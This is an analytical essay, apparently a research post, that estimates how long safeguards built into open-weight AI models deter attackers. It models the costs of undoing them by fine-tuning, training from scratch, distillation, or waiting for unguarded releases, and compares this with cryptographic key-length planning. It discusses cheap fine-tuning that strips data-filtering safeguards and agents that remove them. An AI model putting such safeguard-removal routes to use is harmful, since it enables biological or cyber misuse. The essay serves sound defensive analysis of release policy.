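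F ≤ B < F + K

The safeguard stops only attackers whose budget is at least *F* but less than *F* + *K*. Those with less couldn't have carried out the plan anyway, and those with more can pay for everything. In the example, that means people with between $200,000 and $210,000. For a cyberattack that costs $1,000 apart from the safeguard, it means people with between $1,000 and $11,000, and there are probably far more of them.

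For biology, the argument is mostly right about attackers who start with nothing. It gets stronger as models become more useful, because an attacker who can save $100,000 on experts by using a model has good reason to spend $10,000 unlocking it.

It is weaker for people who already have much of what they need. A trained biologist with access to a laboratory might have to spend only a few thousand dollars more, so a $10,000 safeguard could be the largest remaining cost. Hong and colleagues tested only novices, so their trial doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. *F* should therefore include only what a particular attacker still has to buy, not the full price of a weapons programme.

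The argument also assumes that attackers know their plan will work. But they would have to pay for the compute before finding out whether the restored model gives good advice, and some might decide not to risk the money. The risk probably deters people with a passing interest more than a committed group.

For biological weapons, a $10,000 compute cost adds little to the barriers most outsiders face, but it could matter for insiders. For hacking, the same cost could stop many more people if attackers had no cheaper option. So far, they do have a cheaper option, because capable open models already help with attacks.

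## Calculating how long the safeguard deters

An attacker who can't afford a dangerous capability today will be able to buy it once its price has fallen to their budget. If the cheapest route costs *C* dollars now and gets cheaper by a factor of *r* each year, its price after *t* years is

C ÷ r^t

The safeguard stops deterring an attacker with budget *B* when this price equals *B*. Setting C ÷ r^T equal to *B* and taking logarithms gives the duration *T* in years:

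T = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r)

For example, if *C* is $100,000, *B* is $10,000 and *r* is 4, then *T* is ln 10 ÷ ln 4, or about 1.7 years.

*B* is the money the attacker has left for compute after paying for data, staff and equipment. If *B* grows by a factor of *g* each year, *r* × *g* replaces *r*. A budget that doubled every year would shorten the 1.7 years to 1.1.

Because of the logarithm, every tenfold rise in *C* adds the same amount of time. It adds 6.8 years if *r* is 1.4, 1.6 years if *r* is 4.2, and about eight months if *r* is 28. For the attacker with $10,000, raising the cost from $10,000 to $100,000 adds as much time as raising it from $1 million to $10 million. Raising *C* adds no time if it is still below *B* afterward.

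Sudden savings shorten the forecast. Pilz and colleagues cite research in which specialised chip features, such as support for less precise numbers, raised the computing power a dollar buys by up to tenfold on top of the steady trend. Another tenfold gain would take 6.8 years off a forecast made with an *r* of 1.4.

### The best case

A perfect safeguard would make the protected model useless to an attacker, who would then have to train a new one. The table shows how long this would deter the two example attackers if training the model cost $10 million and they had no other option.

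| Annual cost decline, *r* | Evidence for the rate | Years against $10,000 | Years against $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Cheaper chips alone | 20.5 | 6.8 |
| 2.2 | Experiments on very small training runs | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | Error in predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 8.4 | Combined benchmark scores | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 13 | Catch-up records, central estimate | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 28 | MIRI author's expectation | 2.1 | 0.7 |

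Each rate is an estimate of algorithmic progress multiplied by about 1.4 to account for cheaper chips. The first row is a lower bound because it assumes that nobody finds a better way to train. For the second, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a 1.6-fold yearly gain from better methods at the scale of GPT-2. Multiplying by 1.4 gives about 2.2, not far below the observed 2.5-fold yearly fall in the price of training GPT-2, which Willison quotes.

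The rate of 4.2 appears to have the widest support, but the sources for it did not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the halving time of compute needs between six and eight months, which is a 3- to 4-fold reduction a year, not counting cheaper chips. One used text prediction, one used the price of running models, and one was a guess by a company's chief executive.

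For a $10 million model, the best-supported rate is a 13-fold fall in cost per year. At $3 per chip-hour, $10 million buys well over 10^24 FLOP, and capabilities that need that much compute have been getting cheaper fastest. At this rate, a perfect safeguard would last about 2.7 years against the attacker with $10,000 and 11 months against the one with $1 million. At the slow and fast rates for such capabilities, 4-fold and 27-fold per year, it would last 5 years and 2.1 years against the attacker with $10,000.

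Errors in *C* matter less than errors in *r*. If training actually costs $5 million, the safeguard lasts three months less when *r* is 13. Still, *C* should be the cost of the cheapest training run that would work, which may be far below what the first developer spent. In the discussion of MIRI's estimate, a critic proposed separating models that catch up with inefficiently trained ones, such as Grok 3, from models that catch up with efficiently trained ones. If the first model to reach a capability was trained inefficiently, an attacker's starting cost is lower than what its developer spent.

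### Present safeguards

The formula gives a negative number for present safeguards. Data filtering, which has held up best in published tests, withstood fine-tuning costing $100 to $200. With *C* at $200, *B* at $10,000 and *r* at 4.2, *T* is −2.7 years. Undoing the safeguard would have had to cost 50 times as much to deter this attacker even on the day of release.

Turning the formula round gives the recovery cost a safeguard needs at release to last *T* years:

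C = B × r^T

If the recovery cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, it must start at about $741,000 to deter the attacker with $10,000 for three years. That is about 3,700 times the present $200. Deterring the attacker with $1 million for as long would require a starting cost of $74 million. If the recovery cost falls by a factor of 13 each year, it must start at $22 million to deter even the smaller attacker. This is more than it cost to train the $10 million model, so even a perfect safeguard on that model would fail within three years.

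Small models cannot meet these targets. The 6.9-billion-parameter model in the filtering tests costs about $47,000 to train from scratch, a sixteenth of the $741,000. If the cost of reaching that level of capability falls 4-fold a year, a perfect safeguard on the model would deter the attacker with $10,000 for just over a year.

### A published forecast

The fullest published forecast of this kind is a 2026 forum post about open-weight models and biological weapons. It uses the same logic, with rates of 1.4 and 4.2. Its main example is the DNA model Evo 2, which it estimates cost about $10 million to train. The post forecasts how long that sum would remain out of reach.

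The post states that if the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 per year, it will drop below $100,000 in about four years and below $10,000 in about six. The correct figures are 3.2 and 4.8 years. The error doesn't affect the argument, and the post later uses "~5 years" for the point at which even a perfect safeguard adds little.

The $10 million estimate is probably too high. If Evo 2's developers used their chips as efficiently as the team behind the filtering tests, the final training run, of a 40-billion-parameter model on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, would cost about $4.6 million at $3 per chip-hour. That would shorten the time the safeguard deters from 4.8 years to 4.3. The assumed rate at which training gets cheaper matters more, and it is harder to defend because the evidence on algorithmic progress comes almost entirely from language and image models. Nobody has a comparable record for DNA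 models.

The post also warns that a good safeguard may take years to invent. By the formula, each year of delay shortens the protection for a given capability by a year. Suppose developers need two years to perfect a safeguard for capabilities at Evo 2's level. If the training cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, training such a model from scratch will by then cost about $570,000 instead of $10 million. The safeguard would deter the attacker with $10,000 for 2.8 years instead of 4.8. It would not deter the attacker with $1 million, who could already afford to train a model from scratch.

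### Whether larger models are harder to unlock

The $200 comes from a model with about 7 billion parameters, and the most dangerous models may be much larger. The forum post therefore asks how fast the recovery cost would have to grow with size. It assumes a power law:

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^k

*C₀* is the known recovery cost of a model with *N₀* parameters, and *C* is the cost for a model with *N* parameters. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to unlock if *k* is 1, and a hundred times as much if *k* is 2.

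The table gives the *k* a safeguard would need to keep out the attacker with $10,000 for three years.

| Recovery cost at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, *r* = 1.4 | 70 billion, *r* = 4.2 | 700 billion, *r* = 1.4 | 700 billion, *r* = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The post concludes that safeguards must either improve by one or two orders of magnitude or have a *k* above 1. It says *k* is probably below 1 for many of them, because larger models learn from fewer examples and can work out missing facts from related ones. It says nobody seemed to have published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size. Two papers are now relevant to this question.

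To use them, it helps to split *k* into two parts. The cost of fine-tuning is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the parameters alone contribute 1 to *k*. The rest depends on whether a larger model needs more or fewer tokens to recover the capability.

Rathi and Radford found that undoing each safeguard they tested took a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models. Pretraining compute for their models grows roughly with the square of model size, so *k* must be below 2 for all these safeguards. If this holds for bigger models, a safeguard that costs $200 to undo at 7 billion parameters can't meet the three-year target at 70 billion, because that would require a *k* of 2.1 even with the slower cost decline. It could still meet the target at 700 billion parameters.

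The more encouraging result came in November 2026 from *DETER*, which tests a method that suppresses a subject during pretraining, again with medicine as the stand-in for something dangerous. The researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained without any safeguard. The largest model needed more than five times as much fine-tuning as the smallest. There was no such rise for RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford also used. At the largest size, undoing the suppression took nearly fourteen times as much fine-tuning as undoing RMU. Starting later in pretraining made the suppression harder to undo but made filtering weaker.

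*DETER* says the fivefold rise is in fine-tuning compute, but it compares methods by token count, and the two measures imply very different values of *k*. Suppose the largest model has 30 times as many parameters as the smallest. A fivefold rise in operations would then give a *k* of about 0.5, while a fivefold rise in tokens would give about 1.5, because each token takes more operations on a larger model. If recovery costs $200 at 7 billion parameters, it would cost about $2,000 at 700 billion with the lower *k* and $200,000 with the higher one. The attacker with $10,000 could already afford the lower cost, but the higher one would deter them for about two years if costs fell by a factor of 4.2 each year.

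Neither number is a forecast, because the $200 applies to a different method and the extrapolation covers a hundredfold increase in size. But they show that before relying on a safeguard in a large model, a developer should measure how many tokens recovery takes at several model sizes, using the same attack each time.

### Which rate applies to which route

The forum post's figure of 4.2 for undoing a safeguard assumes that the recovery cost falls as fast as the cost of training from scratch, which is doubtful. Cheaper chips do make it cheaper to fine-tune a released model. But the model's weights never change, so better algorithms help only if they improve fine-tuning itself or if a newer model replaces the old one.

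Many training improvements can't help an attacker who starts from finished weights. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* sorted the records in the NanoGPT speedrun by type and found that changes to the network's design contributed most. An attacker can't give a finished model a new design without substantial retraining. Getting more work out of each chip also helps with fine-tuning, but it accounted for only about 1.1-fold of the speedrun's gains between 2024 and 2026. It may have contributed more before then. The essay attributes to it roughly 2.25-fold of the fall in GPT-2's training cost from 2019 to 2024, or 1.2-fold a year, but warns that the true figure could be negligible.

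Efficiency gains that work equally well at every scale are the most likely to reach a small fine-tuning job, and they have been modest. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the innovations it tested are of this kind, and that their combined gain is less than 10-fold. Spread over a decade, that is at most about 1.3-fold a year, and some of it came from changes in network design.

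A recovery cost therefore probably falls by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8 a year, as long as the protected model remains the attacker's best starting point. At those rates, to last three years against the attacker with $10,000, a safeguard needs an initial recovery cost of $27,000 to $58,000. That is still about 140 to 290 times the present $200, but far less than 3,700 times. The model must also be expensive enough that training a new one costs more than $10,000 throughout those three years.

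This slow decline assumes that the attack stays the same. If someone publishes a method that needs a tenth of the training, the recovery cost immediately falls tenfold, and the safeguard loses four to seven years of protection at these rates. Judging by past safeguards, someone will probably discover such a method, but there is no trend from which to predict when.

A newer model can also make the faster algorithmic rate apply again. Suppose a developer releases a model with the same dangerous capability, the same kind of safeguard and a tenth of the parameters. If unlocking it takes the same number of tokens, the attacker pays a tenth as much. The attacker can then use the new model instead of the old one, which is still as hard to unlock as before.

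Each route thus has its own starting price and its own rate, and the safeguard lasts only until the first of them comes within budget:

T = the smallest of T_undo, T_train, T_distil and T_release

Suppose a $10 million model has a safeguard that costs $100,000 to undo, about 500 times as much as present safeguards. Suppose also that any other model with the dangerous capability is closed, and that the attacker has $10,000.

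| Route | Cost today | Yearly fall | Time until it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the safeguard | $100,000 | 1.4- to 1.8-fold | 3.9 to 6.8 years |
| Train from scratch | $10 million | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
| Distil from a teacher that will answer | $12,500 | 4.6-fold | under 2 months |
| Wait for an unguarded open model | little more than the cost of running it | does not apply | 4 to 7 months |

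Undoing the safeguard is the last route this attacker can afford, even though it initially costs a hundredth as much as training a model from scratch. The two costs cross after about two years, at around $50,000. From then on, training a replacement model is cheaper than undoing the safeguard, so a stronger safeguard would not have deterred this attacker for longer.

This safeguard lasts less than two months if a capable teacher will answer questions about the dangerous subject, and otherwise lasts until another developer publishes an unguarded model. How long it lasts doesn't depend on how hard it is to remove in either case.

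### How uncertain the result is

The rate for training from scratch is the least certain number in the calculation. MIRI's 80% interval for algorithmic progress runs from 2- to 200-fold a year. With cheaper chips included, *r* is between 2.8 and 280. A perfect safeguard on a $10 million model would last between 1.2 and 6.7 years against the attacker with $10,000, and between five months and 2.2 years against the one with $1 million.

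The critic gave a narrower range, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP for the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by 29 September 2026. That is a 4- to 63-fold fall in a year. Against the smaller budget, the perfect safeguard would last 4.1 years at the slowest of these rates and 1.5 years at the fastest.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. Epoch AI warns that such estimates depend on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of the assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

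A planner who wants to be fairly sure how long the protection will last should use the short end of the range. The MIRI author's interval implies about a 10% chance that progress is faster than 200-fold a year. If the rate stayed constant, a planner could be 90% confident that the protection would last at least 1.2 years, but only 50% confident that it would last at least about two.

The planner should calculate a duration for each rate separately and then look at the spread of durations, because averaging the rates first gives a misleading answer. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be 4 or 27. In the best case, the two possible durations are 5 years and 2.1 years, which average about 3.5 years. Putting the average rate of 15.5 into the formula instead gives 2.5 years.

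The rate can also change over time, in which case the planner divides the starting cost by each year's factor in turn. If a $10 million capability gets 28 times cheaper in its first year and 4.2 times cheaper each year after that, it reaches $10,000 after 3.5 years, compared with 2.1 years if the first year's pace continues. This pattern is plausible because followers may make the easiest savings soon after a breakthrough. The slowdown delays only attackers with small budgets, though, because the attacker with $1 million can afford the capability within the first year.

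### Applying the open-model lag

An unguarded open release is likely to end most of these periods early. If only closed models have a capability, an open one will probably match it in four to seven months, while the shortest duration in the best-case table is about eight months. For a strong general capability, then, uncertainty about *r* hardly affects the final answer, because the attacker gets the capability from someone else's release before they can afford to train it, whether training costs fall 4-fold or 28-fold a year.

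If the protected model is open, the safeguard deters misuse at most until the next unguarded open model matches it in capability, which may take about three months or no time.

The cap is looser in two situations. The first is when the model is specialised, like the DNA model Evo 2. The measured lags come from general-purpose language models and from tests of hacking, and a DNA model may have fewer competitors. Its developers should check whether anyone else is training a similar model and, if not, use the cost of training from scratch. The second is when all the leading open developers agree to protect the same capability. The lag then no longer sets the limit, and the slower routes in the calculation begin to matter.

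### Signs that a forecast is failing

Anyone who relies on a forecast should write down in advance what would show it was wrong, as the critic did by giving a date and a number of operations. If the compute cost of a fixed capability falls 13-fold a year, it should fall about 3.6-fold in six months. If it instead falls 10-fold in six months, the yearly rate is 100-fold, and the best case against $10,000 falls from 2.7 years to 1.5.

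| What happens | What to change in the calculation |
|---|---|
| A small developer matches the capability with less compute than the forecast allows | Raise *r* for training from scratch and lower *C* to the new cost |
| Testers restore the capability in far fewer steps than the developer reported | Lower the recovery cost at once |
| An equally capable model appears without the safeguard, or someone shares an unlocked copy | Set the remaining time to zero |
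| A capable teacher model begins to answer questions on the subject | Use the price of distillation |
| A frontier company's training methods leak or become public | Raise *r* and test the forecast at 100 |
| Rental prices for the same amount of computing drop sharply | Lower the price of every route that uses rented chips |
| AI agents can remove the safeguard for someone without training | Count many more people as possible attackers |

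The last of these doesn't change the price of compute, so a forecast in dollars won't capture it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists help with removing safeguards from open-weight biological models as one way coding agents add to the danger. If a safeguard deterred people mainly because they didn't know how to fine-tune a model, it can fail while its recovery cost stays the same.

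Unlocked copies and new attacks need the closest monitoring, because either can end the protection within a day. Training costs usually fall slowly enough that a developer who checks them twice a year will notice before the safeguard stops deterring misuse, but at the fastest rates in the MIRI interval they could drop about 17-fold between checks.

A forecast can also be too pessimistic. The protection will last longer than calculated if open models fall further behind closed ones, other developers adopt the safeguard, or several independent teams try new attacks and fail. Failed attacks provide the most evidence when the testers had as much money as the attacker the safeguard is meant to deter. Surviving $200 of fine-tuning is little evidence that a safeguard would survive $10,000 of it, and a $10,000 test would cost a developer very little compared with training the model.

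## Deciding whether temporary protection is worth building

A safeguard that lasts only a few months can be worth building if people use that time. Cryptographers have long planned for protection that expires, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### How cryptographers planned for expiry

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros, can read it. If the cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys until one works. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys, and so the attacker's work. That protection steadily weakens as computers get cheaper, so the designer has to decide how long it should last and against which attackers.

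Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, calculated how long attackers with different budgets would need, on average, to find a key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The US government adopted DES in 1977, and it uses a 56-bit key that sender and receiver share.

| Attacker's budget | Time with off-the-shelf chips | Time with custom chips | Key length needed in late 1995 |
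|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 38 years | | 50 bits |
| $10,000 | 556 days | | 55 bits |
| $300,000 | 19 days | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| $10 million | 13 hours | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| $300 million | | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

The 1996 report "Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" recommended keys of at least 90 bits to keep newly encrypted data safe from the richest attacker for 20 years. It assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, which added about 14 bits to the 75 needed at the time. It also forecast that in ten years an attacker with $10,000 would find a DES key in less than a week.

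This is the same calculation as for an AI safeguard, but with costs falling about 1.6-fold a year. Fourteen extra bits multiply the attacker's work by about 16,000, a margin that lasts about 20 years at that rate. If costs fell 13-fold a year, as estimated for strong AI capabilities, it would last less than four years.

In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes in Commercial Applications*, Lenstra and Verheul (1999) assumed that DES had protected businesses well enough in 1982 and calculated what would give equal protection later, which avoided guessing who the attackers were. They expected computing power per dollar to grow 100-fold and attackers' budgets to double each decade, so the work of breaking a key had to grow 200-fold per decade. For data that needed to stay secret until 2020, they recommended shared keys of at least 86 bits.

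Lenstra and Verheul treated RSA differently. This widely used system relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, and mathematicians kept finding faster ways to do that. Lenstra and Verheul therefore assumed that better methods would halve the work every 18 months, on top of cheaper computing. Lenstra's *Key Lengths*, a 2004 handbook chapter, combined the two trends into one rule, under which the cost of factoring a given number halves every nine months, or falls 2.5-fold each year.

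### How the forecasts turned out

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights non-profit, announced that it had spent less than a year and less than $250,000 building a machine to search for DES keys. The machine won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours. The result was somewhat lucky, because at 88 billion keys a second the machine had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) gave the cost as $220,000 and the average search time as 4.5 days.

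That result falls between the two estimates Blaze and colleagues had made for a $300,000 budget: 19 days with off-the-shelf chips and 3 hours with custom ones. EFF used custom chips, so the 3-hour estimate was too low for a small organisation's first machine.

The older forecasts of falling costs were less accurate than Dr. Dobb's Journal suggested when it called them "dead-on". Lenstra measures an attack in dollar-days, the price of the machine multiplied by the days it needs. A 1980 estimate put DES at 100 million dollar-days. Halving every 18 months would have brought that down to about 24,000 by 1998, but EFF's machine needed about a million, some 40 times as much. Using Lenstra's price of $130,000 for the machine, the figure would still be 24 times as much. EFF's price included design work, which the 1980 estimate left out.

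The forecast for factoring was much further off. Lenstra estimated in 2004 that factoring a 1,024-bit number would cost at most 400 million dollar-days. If that cost had halved every nine months, it would now be below one dollar-day. Yet the largest RSA challenge number anyone has factored, RSA-260, has only 862 bits, according to Cook's *New RSA number factored*. Eric Lu factored it on 3 September 2026, breaking a record set in February 2020, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), an entry in a catalogue of prime numbers. Scientific American reports that Lu has given few details of the method, so it is unclear how much of the advance came from better mathematics.

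A rate that combined two exponential trends proved badly wrong over two decades, although someone may have factored larger numbers in secret, and nobody is known to have built the special machine on which Lenstra based his estimate. Lenstra had warned that such figures might need revising the next day. The failure is a good reason not to extend a 13-fold yearly fall in AI training costs far beyond the few years of data that support it.

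### Where the comparison fails

Cryptographers could overestimate an attacker with little harm, because the result was only a longer key than necessary. Blaze and colleagues point out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key.

No known AI safeguard works like this. Data filtering comes closest, since it raised the tested recovery cost from about $1 to at least $102 for less than 1% more training compute. That increase is equivalent to adding nearly seven key bits, but nobody knows how to add another seven with as little extra compute. DES was also much more expensive to break at the start. When it was new, critics estimated that a machine to recover one key a day would cost about $20 million.

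Released weights also can't be recalled, which makes them more like an encrypted file that an attacker has already copied than like a weak cryptographic standard, which can be replaced. Lenstra notes that such data must stay unreadable for as long as the secret matters, even if someone discovers a better attack, because the owner can't re-encrypt the attacker's copy.

Many secrets lose their value with time. Blaze and colleagues mention money transfers, which need protection only briefly, and company plans, which need it for a few years. But a method for making a weapon stays dangerous until someone builds a defence against it, so delay alone doesn't solve the problem as it can for a secret that expires.

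One warning from cryptography does apply to AI safeguards. Lenstra and Verheul found that failures almost always came from a mistake in the overall design of a system rather than from a key that was too short. An attacker who can distil a capability or download an unguarded model can likewise avoid the recovery cost.

### What delay is worth

O'Brien and colleagues see data filtering as one layer of protection among several, as do Rathi and Radford. The best argument for this view is that filtering adds less than 1% to training compute, so it doesn't have to stop an attacker with $10,000 to be worthwhile. It can stop people who would give up after a simple attempt, and it survives the harmless fine-tuning that accidentally removes some other safeguards.

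However, filtering has drawbacks beyond the compute it uses. Casper and colleagues note that the filter O'Brien and colleagues used also removed many harmless documents. Layers of protection built into the weights are also less independent than they look, because an attacker who has the model can work on all of them.

The forum post on open-weight models and biological weapons sets a stricter standard. It recommends giving less priority to safeguards whose recovery cost doesn't grow faster than model size, unless they serve some purpose other than making misuse expensive. It also recommends concentrating on large models, because falling costs will soon make safeguards on small ones trivial to undo. The argument is strongest as a rule for funding research. Far more money and talent go into making training cheaper than into making safeguards stronger, so researchers should look for safeguards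 that become more effective as models grow. The argument is a weaker reason to leave out a filter that already exists and costs very little.

Even thousands of fine-tuning steps cost so little that Casper and colleagues leave open whether anyone can build enough tamper resistance to matter. They don't know how much the difficulty of obtaining training data hinders attackers. They suggest that methods applied after pretraining may have fundamental limits, and they propose running tamper-resistance methods for longer or during pretraining. The November 2026 experiment that suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining gives some support to intervening at that stage, but its models were far too small to settle the question.

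Others care more about what people do while a safeguard lasts than about how strong it is. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between limiting the most advanced models and limiting a fixed capability. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, so a government can monitor them. A fixed capability gets cheaper to train every year, so a government that wanted to contain it forever would have to watch more and more people and ever smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion. The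 Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that controls on nuclear weapons were enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that AI lacks.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases so that it ends later, and researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities sooner so that it starts earlier. Forecasting is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the model, but a test that warns defenders six months earlier gives them as much extra time to prepare as a safeguard that lasts six months longer.

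Pilz and colleagues likewise think how well society's defences work depends on the time between discovery and spread. They want governments to require large developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. Cloud companies could check their customers and shut down models that are causing harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also treats adaptation as a complement to limiting what models can do.

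The main objection is that the buffer may be too short. Toner concedes that several new threats could arrive within a few years, or that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The value of a delay therefore depends on which defences people can finish before it ends.

### What defenders can finish in time

Fixing software is the fastest defence with good evidence behind it. Pesoli and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated high-severity. Mozilla later credited Mythos Preview, a more capable model with restricted access, with finding 271 of the bugs addressed in Firefox 150. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources.

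By October, an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders had already made use of a small adaptation buffer, repairing hundreds of flaws with a restricted model about six months before anyone reported that ability in an open-weight model. But the repairs protected only people who installed the updates, because each published fix also shows attackers where the old flaw is.

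Finding flaws is no longer the slowest part of the work. Pesoli and colleagues split the cost of an accepted fix into several stages, which gives roughly

cost per fix = (G + V + R + T) ÷ number of real flaws

*G* is the cost of generating reports of possible flaws, *V* of checking them, *R* of preparing repairs and *T* of reviewing and shipping them. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $10 each, and 100 of them describe real flaws. At $150 an hour, checking each report for an hour costs $150,000, and spending ten hours on each real flaw costs another $150,000. The total is $310,000, or $3,100 per fix. Making the reports free would save only 3%. Pesoli and colleagues think the problem is worst in open-source projects, where AI can increase the number of reports without adding people to maintain the software.

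Screening DNA orders also requires no new scientific discovery. Companies that make DNA can check customers and sequences before shipping, and Pilz and colleagues argue that this could stop an attacker even when the knowledge is widely available. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Governments can also drop screening rules. Toner cites the rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so a three-year plan has to allow for a change of government.

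Vaccines take longer to prepare. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. That was exceptionally fast, and vaccinating the public took longer still. Toner therefore suggests investing beforehand in factories that can expand production quickly, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems that detect outbreaks early. Toner also lists a universal flu vaccine and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, but these need discoveries that nobody can schedule.

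The timings below are rough judgements. They assume that work starts at once and has steady funding.

| Time available | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Fix many flaws in well-staffed projects whose users get automatic updates | Stockpile protective equipment and extend screening among willing DNA suppliers |
| Three years | Improve security at hospitals, utilities and neglected open-source projects | Make screening a legal duty in some countries, expand disease monitoring and prepare vaccine factories |
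| Five years | Replace much of the equipment that no longer receives updates | Possibly have some vaccines or drugs that work against whole families of viruses |

Open models usually lag by four to seven months, so only part of the first row is realistic. Defenders can make the best use of a short delay if they have already organised the work and need the new model only to carry it out.

### Where attackers keep the advantage

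Large developers will usually have stronger models than attackers, but that doesn't guarantee a working defence. Pilz and colleagues expect some fields, such as biotechnology, to favour attackers heavily. A better model might design a good vaccine in days, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade the public to take it. Similarly, a model can find a software flaw in an old medical device and write a fix, but the device stays vulnerable until someone installs it, which may never happen.

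The gap between defenders' and attackers' models also matters. It is widest when the attackers are individuals with little money, and narrower when they are states or companies that can train models close to the frontier. Pilz and colleagues point out that even near a performance ceiling, large developers could still run many more copies for defence.

Some defences have drawbacks. An automated system that protects a network may need permission to make decisions without human approval, and protecting people from AI-written manipulation might require reading their private messages. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments may have to limit the spread of a capability when the attacker's advantage is too large or the defence too invasive. Toner agrees that stronger models can help defenders in some cases, but treats them as only one part of the preparation.

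### Putting a price on the delay

A developer can compare protections by what each month of delay costs:

cost per month = cost to the defender ÷ (T_with − T_without)

*T_with* and *T_without* are how long the capability stays out of the attacker's reach with and without the safeguard, assuming the attacker takes the cheapest route in each case. Any useful abilities the model loses should count against the safeguard.

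Filtering the data for a model that costs $10 million to train would add about $83,000. Suppose that the filter raised the cost of recovering the removed capability to $100,000, that no teacher model would answer questions on the subject, and that no equally capable open model existed. Against the attacker with $10,000, the safeguard would last until another developer released such a model, probably four to seven months later. Each month of protection would cost between $12,000 and $21,000. Spending another $1 million to strengthen the safeguard would gain no time, because the other developer's release would still end the protection.

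Recovering what the filter removed now costs about $200, so the filter doesn't delay this attacker, and the developer shouldn't count on it for time to prepare.

Delaying attackers is worth more if a defence will eventually be ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 1% chance of happening in each month that attackers have the capability and defenders aren't ready. If the defence takes three years to build, the chance of an attack before it is ready is about 30%, and six months of protection at the start reduces that to 26%. If the defence is never finished, the chance of an attack within 20 years is 91%, and the same six months reduce it only to 90.5%. The reduction is roughly eight times as large when the defence is finished in three years. Any delay beyond the point when the defence is ready adds no benefit.

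### Which models to protect and which to hold back

The first models to protect are those that would give attackers something they can't already get. In practice, these are the most capable open models and specialised models with few competitors. Among them, a developer should start with capabilities that depend on knowledge that can be separated from the rest, because filtering works better on biology than on hacking. It should also prioritise harms against which people are already building a defence. The lowest priorities are small models that an attacker could retrain for a few thousand dollars and models less capable than an unguarded one that is already available.

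Holding back the weights is the better choice when all of the following are true:

- No open model already offers the dangerous capability.
- Testers with the likely attacker's budget can undo the safeguard, or will probably be able to before the defence is ready.
- The possible harm is severe enough to outweigh what users would lose by waiting for the weights.

While the release is delayed, the developer can still sell access through its own servers and give defenders and researchers early access. Delay is currently the only one of the two measures that reliably gains time against an attacker with $10,000. A rival's release can cut that time short, so the delay needs a review date and a list of defences to finish.

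Casper and colleagues describe several ways to release a model that fall between closed and open. A developer can first give the weights to a small group, or keep some of the model's layers on its own servers while users run the rest. Splitting the model slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers if there are only a few. A developer could also tie the model to particular secure chips or encrypt it so that it works only with the developer's help. But secure chips are costly to deploy widely, and the encryption method so far works only on models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the billions in a modern language model.

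It is most important to recalculate just before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights. After that, the schedule should follow the rate at which costs fall. The US government planned to review DES every five years, during which computing costs would fall about tenfold. At 13-fold a year, the cost of training an AI capability falls tenfold in about 11 months, so checking twice a year leaves some margin. If a new attack or an unguarded rival model shortens the expected protection, the developer should tell the people working on patches, screening and stockpiles that they have less time.
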